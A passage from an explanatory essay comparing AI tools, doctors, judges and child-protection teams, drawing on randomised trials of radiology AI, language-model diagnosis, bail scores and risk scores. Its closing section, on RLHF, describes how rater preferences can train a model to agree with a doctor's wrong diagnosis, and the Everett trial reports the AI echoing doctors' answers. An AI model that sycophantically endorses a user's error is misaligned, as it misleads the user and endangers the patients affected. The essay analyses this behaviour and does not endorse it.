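The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78 per cent. Screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, but there are good signs that the extra detections in this trial were beneficial. The position paper reports that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes,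 and Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for non-invasive ones.

MASAI provides good evidence of augmentation, since radiologists with AI found more cancers and did less work than radiologists without it. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms and how much from the program's help in reading them, because the AI group received both.

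It also can't show complementarity, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. Evidence from elsewhere doesn't settle how well AI would have done alone. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI alone outperformed radiologists in studies where they read selected sets of images, but was only about as accurate as radiologists on past mammograms from ordinary screening.

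Norwegian records suggest that the radiologists helped find cancers on low-scoring mammograms. The version of the program used in MASAI gave 87 per cent of the cancers found by Norwegian screening a score of 10. If the program alone had cleared every mammogram that scored below 10, it would have missed the other 13 per cent. A newer version would have missed 6.5 per cent.

Researchers could use MASAI's recorded scores to work out which women the AI program would have recalled on its own. But a comparison with the radiologists' decisions would be biased in the radiologists' favor, because doctors investigated only the women whom radiologists recalled (the selective labels problem).

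## Doctors working with language models

The program in the Swedish trial only reads mammograms, but a language model can read a written account of almost any patient and suggest diagnoses, tests and treatments. If those suggestions are better than the doctor's own, it is unclear what a patient gains when the doctor makes the final decision.

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran an early randomised test of how access to GPT-4 affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed next steps. Graders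 scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 per cent and scored 16 points above the doctors who worked without it (interval 2 to 30). The doctors gained little from using GPT-4 even though it scored higher alone, and they may have asked it the wrong things. Goh and colleagues had refined their own prompt and gave GPT-4 each case in full, while the doctors chose what to type.

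### AI as a first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases but changed how doctors worked with GPT-4. They instructed the model to analyse each case independently and then compare its analysis with the doctor's. It produced a table of possible diagnoses, showing whether each came from the doctor, the AI or both, with brief comments on the evidence. Doctors could question the model before settling on an answer.

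Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them.

| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| **Doctors without AI** | 75% |
| **Doctors with AI as second opinion** | 82% |
| **Doctors with AI as first opinion** | 85% |
| **AI alone** | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with the AI than without it, whether they saw its opinion first or second. The 3-point difference between the two orders was indistinguishable from zero (interval −1.7 to 7.6), though the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most directly, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (interval 1.1 to 16).

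AI alone had the highest score, but its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant. Its mean score was 87 per cent and its median was 89.5. The abstract gives means for the doctors but a figure of 90 for the AI, which appears to be the rounded median. The AI therefore seems to lead the first-opinion group by 5 points, when the difference in means is only 2. The trial also had too few AI answers, only 30, to establish that the assisted doctors did as well as the AI. The AI's score may be slightly too low, because it listed seven next steps in no particular order and the graders counted only the first three.

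The score for doctors without AI comes from the second-opinion group's initial answers. Some of that group's improvement could therefore come from looking at the case twice. The first-opinion group answered only once, so its gain is better evidence that the AI helped.

Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working, since doctors alone and GPT-4 alone both scored about the same as in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but their participants were also more used to AI. By their count, 8 per cent were first-time users, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial.

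### How the doctor's answer changes the AI's

Everett and colleagues suspect that doctors who saw the AI's opinion first anchored on it, meaning they stayed close to it because it came first. Anchoring would have raised their scores in a trial where the AI was usually right, but it would do harm whenever the AI was wrong. The researchers did not test directly whether the doctors anchored.

Everett and colleagues did find signs that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. In 58 cases, half from each group, they checked whether the AI's five diagnoses included all three that a doctor had initially given. This happened in 3 per cent of cases when the AI had not been given the doctor's answers, and in 48 per cent when it had. For next steps, the figures were 24 and 52 per cent. The model had been instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but a language model generates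 text from everything in the conversation, including anything it has been told to set aside. The researchers also suggest that training on human feedback may have rewarded agreement.

If three of the AI's five diagnoses repeat the doctor's, only two can be ones the doctor missed. The doctor may also take the repetition as independent support, much as the radiologists in the earlier experiment counted the same shadow twice. This analysis was unplanned and covered only two of the six cases, but a hospital can easily guard against the problem by running the model on the case in a separate conversation, before anyone gives it the doctor's answer, and comparing the two afterwards.

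### Good advice that doctors reject

Newer models have widened the gap between the AI's accuracy on its own and the accuracy of doctors who use it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis among their three answers 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestion and 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone.

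The doctors in the AI group first answered without help, and 25.4 per cent of those answers were right, compared with 37.2 per cent in the other group. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. If so, comparing their answers before and after the advice would exaggerate the AI's benefit, which is a reason to prefer the comparison between randomised groups.

These doctors corrected their answer in 85 of the 178 cases where they were wrong and GPT-5 was right. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. As in most of the seven clinical studies described earlier, the doctors lost far more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice.

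Doctors are more willing to change their minds when the AI cites sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links them to its answer. With it, 46 dermatologists improved from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent on multiple-choice questions. The paper's counts imply that the system alone would have scored about 87.5 per cent, higher than the doctors using it, so this was augmentation without complementarity. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and the system was wrong, but rejected its advice in 61 of the 171 where it was right and they were wrong.

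Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors whether each source supported the system's answer.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor accepts the correction** | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| **Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor holds firm** | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The system was right more often when a source supported its answer, so a supporting source was a useful clue overall. But doctors who thought a source supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct answer. The numbers are small, and the trial did not randomize the sources. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, so the table doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds.

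A weak model may make doctors faster and more confident without making them more accurate. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial in which 82 doctors, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three published cases. Those using Prof. Valmed, a language model approved for medical use in Europe, got 33.3 per cent of diagnoses right, compared with 35.0 per cent for the others. The model alone also scored 33.3 per cent. Doctors with the model took 94 seconds per case instead of 206. After they used it, their average confidence rose from 39 to 57 per cent and their accuracy from 22 to 33 per cent, so they became more overconfident.

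Medical students did much better in another rheumatology trial. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model beat both students without one and the model alone, a rare case of complementarity. In the published version, accuracy among 68 students was 77.5 per cent with the model and 32.4 per cent without it. Students with the model spent longer on each case, 505 seconds against 287, whereas the doctors using Prof. Valmed sped up. The two trials used different cases, so the extra time may not be why the students did well.

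Most of these trials score doctors on diagnosis, but a patient can have the right diagnosis and the wrong treatment. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used 100 real requests from general doctors to specialists, and had specialists rate thousands of possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. They then randomised the order in which 101 doctors worked with and without AI. The doctors did better with GPT-5.4 than without it, but still worse than many AI systems alone. They often left out the model's valuable recommendations. If they had included these, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and the AI. Like oracle accuracy, this measures the possible gain, but the doctors had to recognise the valuable recommendations without seeing the specialists' ratings.

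The AI systems made errors that could cause severe harm in between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. Over 80 per cent of these errors were omissions, in which the AI failed to recommend something it should have. Omissions are hard for a doctor to catch by checking the AI's answer line by line, because the missing recommendation does not appear in it.

### Talking to a simulated patient

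In a written case, someone has already done part of the doctor's work by deciding which facts to include. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied 13 Spanish family doctors who questioned simulated patients aloud in 260 consultations. In some of these, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their three answers in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent of those without it.

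The assistant also ran in the consultations without AI, hidden from the doctor, which shows how often doctors would have made the same mistakes anyway. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of the 51 consultations where the doctor could see it and 19 of the 47 where the doctor couldn't. Most of the 29 matches probably happened because the wrong diagnosis was plausible to begin with, but a researcher who looked only at the visible suggestions would blame automation bias for all of them. After adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion raised the rate of matching by 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the harm is likely but unproven.

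The assisted doctors performed about as well as the AI's own suggestions, and the study was too small to show whether either was better. The label "AI alone" for those suggestions is slightly misleading because the AI received only the answers to the doctor's questions, so its accuracy depended on the doctor's skill at taking a history.

The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases and to do harm in the easiest quarter of cases. Some of this pattern would appear by chance, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors had got wrong. A case that a few doctors missed through bad luck would count as hard, and other doctors would do better on it even if the assistant were useless. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

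### A trial with patients in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these trials, measured outcomes for real patients at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work there that doctors do elsewhere. The researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 officers a tool built on GPT-4o, which read the officer's notes during the consultation and flagged problems in green, yellow or red. The officers could ignore it.

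Between April and July 2025 the trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77).

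The raw figures alone give an odds ratio of about 1.08, which points the other way. This can happen when the two groups' patients are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates. Suppose there were only two clinics:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic with sicker patients** | 40 of 1,000 fail (4%) | 90 of 3,000 fail (3%) |
| **Clinic with healthier patients** | 30 of 3,000 fail (1%) | 8 of 1,000 fail (0.8%) |
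| **Both clinics** | 70 of 4,000 fail (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 fail (2.45%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjustment in effect compares patients within the same clinic. The Kenyan groups were also spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic treated 23 per cent of the AI group's patients and 9 per cent of the other group's, while another treated 2 per cent and 13 per cent respectively. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and individual officer, since some officers' patients may also do worse than others'.

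The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but its interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The estimate corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, and treatment seldom failed in either group, so the results don't rule out a modest benefit.

An expert panel reviewed 2,000 consultations and found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of officers with AI. But better notes don't guarantee better care, especially when officers can copy the AI's text into them. The trial found no difference between officers with and without AI in how often they prescribed antibiotics correctly.

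The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel considered the officer's response justified in 28 per cent of cases. This looks like the same reluctance as in the nephrology trial, but with real patients, and it may have limited the tool's effect. No patients received care from the AI alone, so the trial could test only for augmentation.

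### Whether doctors will hold the AI back

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI alone will probably soon outperform both doctors alone and doctors using AI at the thinking parts of medicine, such as diagnosis and choosing treatment. They say that once the AI is consistently better than the doctor, adding a doctor to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

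Some of the evidence for better AI comes from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 76 patients there. Two senior doctors and o1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. Two other doctors graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from the AI. The table shows how often the lists contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

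| | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On arrival** | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| **After seeing an emergency doctor** | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| **On admission to a ward** | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI's lead was largest when the least information was available, and by the time of admission it had nearly disappeared against the better doctor. The comparison included only two doctors, who were reading records and not treating the patients. In separate teaching cases, an early version of o1 was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses too dangerous to miss.

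Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out more of the essay's evidence, including the two reviews described earlier in which teams rarely beat a stronger AI. The essay also relies on one trial with real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. That is strong evidence for automating a narrow task with a measurable target, and weaker evidence about diagnosing chest pain. (One of the essay's authors runs a health AI company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.)

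The kidney and skin trials fit the prediction, because the doctors lowered the AI's score in both. But as in the earlier example of the 1,000 scans, complementarity is still possible with a stronger AI, though harder to achieve.

Critics reply that the written cases leave out much of what doctors do. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that patients with chest pain would not want a language model to treat them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), Gustavo Carneiro points out that emergency care includes physical examination, teamwork and real-time decisions. Joseph Alderman adds that patients with similar medical facts may need different treatment.

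Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine. The review found that the models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those models were probably much weaker than today's.

The reply is strongest on physical examination. In these trials the doctor and the AI read the same text, so the doctor has no contextual information to add, which removes one of the main reasons for having a team. At the bedside, a doctor can notice that a patient is struggling for breath or wincing when touched. But this shows only that someone has to examine the patient. A nurse could do that and pass the findings to the AI, and so could a doctor who had no power to overrule the AI's diagnosis.

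Doctors' advantage is less certain in taking a medical history. In simulated consultations cited in the *JAMA* essay, doctors who judged the conversations rated 85 per cent of the histories taken by a Google system favourably, compared with 50 per cent of those taken by doctors. Real patients may be harder to question than simulated ones, especially if they are confused, frightened or hiding something, but the written cases don't show that doctors would question them better.

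Patients' preferences can also change which treatment is right. Two people with the same cancer may reasonably choose differently if an operation offers a longer life but a long and painful recovery. An AI could ask patients what they want when a doctor doesn't, but a trial that marks every treatment plan against one answer key can't show whether the AI or the doctor would serve those patients better.

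## Discretion in courts and child protection

A judge who sets bail has to weigh harms to different people, unlike a patient deciding whether a longer life is worth a painful recovery. The defendant suffers if detention was needless, and someone else suffers if a released defendant commits a crime. The judge has to predict how likely the defendant is to commit a crime if released, and then judge what to do given how bad each kind of mistake would be.

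Suppose needless bail does ℓ times as much harm as releasing someone who then commits a crime. If the probability of a crime is p, releasing the defendant has an expected cost of p and imposing bail has an expected cost of ℓ(1 − p). Bail is the better choice only if

p > ℓ / (1 + ℓ)

If needless bail and wrong release are equally bad, the threshold for setting bail is a 50 per cent chance that the defendant will commit a crime. It falls to 33 per cent if needless bail is half as bad as wrong release, and rises to 67 per cent if it is twice as bad. Two judges can therefore agree that a defendant has a 40 per cent chance of committing a crime and still disagree about bail. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, calls the choice of threshold normative, meaning that better data can't settle it.

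Officials could leave the prediction to a program and keep only the judgement, but in practice they keep discretion over both. They may know something the program doesn't, such as whether a defendant has shown remorse, although tiredness or a defendant's manner can also mislead a judge. Judges may also care about deterrence and punishment as well as future crime. In child protection, the law sometimes settles the matter regardless of the forecast. In Colorado, for example, staff must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history (Grimon and Mills, *Better Together?*, 2026). Kosuke Imai, in a 2025 talk on *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, suggested that officials also keep discretion because people want to be able to hold "someone, rather than something" accountable.

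### A trial of a bail score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, rates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The recommendation therefore includes a judgement about how much risk to accept.

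For 1,891 people arrested for the first time in the study, chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation.

| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| **Bail** | Bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| **Release** | Bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| **Bail** | Release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a judge agreed with a risk score in 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and 76 per cent after seeing it. Seeing the score did not significantly change how often the judge imposed bail needlessly or released defendants who then committed a new crime, either overall or by race or sex.

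They could measure this despite selective labels because randomisation should give both groups the same number of people who would behave if released. For example, if five fewer of those people go free when the judge sees the score, the judge must have set needless bail for five more.

The score was never used alone to decide a case, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended. Replacing the judge's decisions with the score's recommendations would change only the cases where the two differed. Among the 943 defendants whose judge did not see the score, the judge released 195 for whom it would have recommended bail and set bail for 89 for whom it would have recommended release.

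Records show what the 195 did after release. Suppose police arrested 50 of them again (an invented figure). The judge was wrong about those 50, and the score would have been wrong about the other 145, which is 95 more errors. Nobody knows what the 89 would have done if released. If all of them would have behaved, the score would have avoided 89 errors, and if none would have, it would have added 89. The score alone would therefore have made between 6 and 184 more errors than the judge, so in this example the judge does better whatever the 89 would have done. The actual method also uses evidence from the other group to narrow the range, and it allows for chance.

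The study found that the score alone would have imposed considerably more needless bail than the judge, but it found no clear difference in wrong releases. Whether the judge or the score did better therefore depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a release that ends in misconduct.

| Type of misconduct | Share of cases in which it occurred | Judge alone is clearly better if needless bail is at least |
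|---|---|---|
| **Missed court date** | 18% | 1.63 times as bad |
| **New crime** | 25% | 1.78 times as bad |
| **New violent crime** | 5% | 0.35 times as bad |

If the two mistakes are weighted equally, the judge was clearly better than the score alone only at anticipating violent crime. The overall results for the other two outcomes are ambiguous, although for non-white defendants the score alone also made significantly more errors about new crime. The score was not clearly better than the judge at any relative weighting of the two mistakes from 0.01 to 100.

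Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts behind the score to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. It would have imposed much more needless bail than the judge in every group. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, and the researchers told it to recommend bail if the risks were "too high" without defining that. The model had to decide how much risk was too much as well as predict the risk, so its poor result may partly reflect a low threshold.

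These are interim results from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. The method also counts bail as correct for anyone who would have offended if released, even though a defendant can pay bail and still offend.

### Why an earlier estimate was more optimistic

In a 2018 paper, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to estimate the effects of letting an algorithm choose whom to jail before trial. By their estimate, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail about 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

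One reason for the difference is that Kleinberg and colleagues separated prediction from judgement by keeping the number of people in jail fixed and testing whether the algorithm could better choose whom to jail. In Dane County, following the score would have meant setting bail for 36 per cent of defendants, while the judge set it for 25 per cent. Even when a score ranks defendants well, using it can lead to more mistakes than a judge makes if the threshold is too low. Setting bail for only the 25 per cent of defendants with the highest risk would have matched the New York test more closely.

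The New York estimate also depended on a stronger assumption, that jailed defendants were about as risky as released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. If judges had jailed people partly because of warning signs that were not in the records, the estimate would be too favourable to the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by comparing strict and lenient judges who received similar cases, and the algorithm still did better than the judges. The Dane County method does not depend on this assumption, but it gives a range instead of a single figure.

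The algorithms and the judges differed too. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model, whereas the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for a few facts about the defendant. The difference in algorithms may matter less than it seems, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than simpler methods. Grimon and Mills point out that an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

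Finally, the New York simulation assumed that courts would follow the algorithm. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that courts using risk scores have rarely reduced jailing as much as hoped, and that researchers mostly blame judges' uneven compliance. Uneven compliance helps explain why giving judges scores as advice has had disappointing results, but not why the Dane County score would have done no better by itself.

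Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. But given one defendant who later misbehaved and one who didn't, typical pretrial tools rate the first as riskier 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Judges often override the scores, and few studies show when overriding them improves decisions.

Uneven overrides can also widen racial disparities. Fogliato and colleagues describe Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in jailing grew after judges began using a risk score. Judges in whiter counties followed the score more often, and judges were more likely to override a low or moderate rating if the defendant was Black.

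### A risk score for child protection in Colorado

Child protection agencies must decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, usually within minutes. In the large Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, teams of about five social workers discuss each report and send an investigator in about 30 per cent of cases. Between November 2020 and March 2022, in a randomised trial covering 4,681 children, teams received a risk score for some families but not others.

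The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years. That chance is below 0.5 per cent for a score of 1 and 48 per cent for a score of 20. The score mostly summarises the family's past contact with child protection, which staff could already look up, and does not use the new allegation.

Children whose teams could see the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child from a baseline of 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.068). An index of six signs of possible maltreatment, including injuries, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). This is promising but not conclusive, partly because Grimon and Mills registered the six measures in advance but not how they would combine them.

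The teams achieved this without investigating more families, or even more of the families with high scores, so a study that measured only reliance on the score would have found almost no effect. They chose better on grounds other than the score. Investigators found injuries on 6 per cent of the children they visited when the team had no score, and on about 11 per cent when it had one. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had fewer signs of harm afterwards, though the difference was only marginally significant.

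With the score available, the teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think about how the latest report fitted into it. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. But the trial did not test whether the number itself mattered or whether seeing any score reminded people to consider the family's history.

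There are also good reasons not to investigate every child with a high score. Suppose one child has a score of 20 and a social worker who already visits every week, while another has a score of 8, a new adult in the home and a fresh bruise. The first child is more likely to enter foster care, but an investigation may do more good for the second.

The trial provides evidence of augmentation. Complementarity is less certain because the law did not allow decisions based on the score alone, so Grimon and Mills had to simulate them. They estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, which would be complementarity.

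Access to the score also seemed to reduce racial disparities. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, but teams with access investigated both groups at similar rates. The sample included only about 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain, and the trial could easily have missed an increase in harm among the Black children whom teams no longer investigated.

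### Results from Pennsylvania and a second Colorado county

Supervisors in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, responded to high scores more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors could see a score, the children at highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care and receive services. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities widened in decisions or outcomes.

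Fewer reports are a good sign but an imperfect measure of safety. In the Colorado trial, signs of harm fell even though new reports did not fall significantly. Children in foster care also spend less time with the families who might be reported, so the extra placements in Northampton County could explain some of the reduction in reports there.

Whether those placements helped the children is partly a matter of judgement. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* describes a United Nations report that criticises American agencies for removing children when the underlying problem is poverty. If staff respond to high scores by removing more children, a score that predicts removal can also look more accurate as a result. Jason Baron told StateScoop that the tool is meant to draw attention to a family and is not an instruction to remove the child.

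Elsewhere, staff have made little visible use of scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of team discussions about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, some of which included a score. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they often said that it gave too much weight to the past or missed the context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

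The wider Douglas County trial also found modest effects, but the pandemic disrupted it and left it unable to detect most effects on children. The transcripts don't rule out the subtler influence that Grimon and Mills describe, because a score can change what a team discusses without anyone saying they changed their mind.

### Overriding a faulty score

An error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether staff notice bad advice. In 2016 the county scored reports from 1 to 20 to help its hotline staff decide which to investigate. It later found that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen some scores that were too high or too low.

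Fogliato and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff decisions moved closer to the scores after they began using the tool, but staff were less likely to follow a score that was wrong. They still investigated high-risk cases when the score understated the risk. They had access to the call and the family's records, so they could have noticed that a low score did not fit the facts.

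This looks like corrective override in real work, although many of the errors were small. Staff who departed from a faulty score moved towards the score the tool should have shown, but that was not necessarily the right decision, because even a correctly calculated score does not establish whether a child was in danger.

Staff were slightly too willing to follow the tool when it flagged a case as very high risk. In those cases they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation, so rejecting the tool's advice took more effort than accepting it.

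Introducing the score did not significantly change racial or economic disparities. The disparities were much smaller than they would have been if decisions had been based on the score alone, because staff also considered other information. Together with the Colorado results, this suggests that human discretion can reduce disparities, but in Kentucky it increased them, so keeping a person in charge does not by itself make decisions fairer or less fair.

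### Why scores may help more in child protection

Douglas County shows that the contrast between the two fields is not absolute, but the best evidence of benefit comes from child protection. There are several possible explanations for this.

One possible explanation is the information that staff have. Child protection teams know about the new allegation, which the Colorado score leaves out, and the score summarizes a long history that is tedious to read. A bail score summarizes only a handful of facts, which a judge can take in quickly. The larger benefits in complicated cases support this explanation only indirectly, because no trial here varied how much information staff had or how hard it was to read.

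Team discussion may also help, because a colleague can question either the score or someone's reason for ignoring it. Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more in larger teams, but workers were not randomly assigned to teams, so the finding doesn't establish that team size caused the difference. Evidence from Northampton County, where supervisors received the score, suggests that a team like Colorado's isn't essential.

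Results may also depend on what the score predicts and how staff use it. Allegheny County's first tool predicted new reports as well as removals. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department explains that it stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The Dane County tool combined three predictions with a threshold and gave the judge a recommendation. An agency that can investigate only 30 per cent of reports has to choose which ones, so predictions are useful even if nobody agrees on a threshold, whereas a judge has no such quota. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment in either field has compared a bare prediction with a recommendation.

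Incentives are the least tested explanation. A judge may face public anger when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can identify the detained defendants who would not have offended if released. This should make judges too harsh and less willing to follow advice to release. In Dane County, however, the judge was more lenient than the score. Allegheny County's approval rule offers better evidence that incentives affect the use of advice, although the county did not assign the rule at random.

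Some of the contrast may come from what the researchers measured. The Dane County trial counted correct and incorrect bail decisions, while the Colorado trial tracked children's injuries. If the Colorado researchers had scored each decision only by whether it matched the child's predicted risk, they would have missed the improvement, because the teams did not investigate more high-scoring children.

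## Whether training on human feedback makes AI a collaborator

The Colorado risk score forecasts one event from a family's records, whether or not social workers like the forecast. By contrast, developers train language models partly on what people think of their answers. This training rewards a model for giving people what they want, which is a reason to hope that language models will make better partners for a doctor or a judge.

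### How the training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already answer questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual procedure. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score r. In the widely used Bradley-Terry formula, the scores have to predict the raters' choices:

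chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have the same score, raters should split evenly between them. If one answer scores one point higher, 73 per cent of raters should prefer it, rising to 88 per cent if it scores two points higher.

Developers then adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − (1/β) × drift from the starting model

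Drift (technically, the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is zero if the trained model gives every answer the same probability as the starting model did, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. Without this penalty, the model might settle on strange text that happens to score well because the reward model has never seen anything like it. The number β sets how hard the developers push for reward. At the optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

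starting probability × e^(β × reward)

Suppose a doctor suggests a wrong diagnosis. The starting model agrees 20 per cent of the time and otherwise corrects the doctor. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 60 per cent of comparisons, which gives it a lead of 0.41 points. After training, the model agrees 27 per cent of the time if β is 1, 65 per cent if β is 5, and 94 per cent if β is 10. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the model to agree nearly every time. By the same arithmetic, the model would correct the doctor more often if raters preferred corrections.

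### Two roles for people

Training an AI on human feedback doesn't determine whether people take part in its decisions, although the phrase "human feedback" suggests that they stay involved. A hospital could train a program on thousands of radiologists' ratings and then let it read scans alone. It could also train a program entirely on biopsy results and use it only to advise radiologists.

The hopeful argument moves from the first role to the second:

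1. People supply the signal that trains the model.
2. The reward captures what those people approve of.
3. People approve of answers that bring them closer to their goals.
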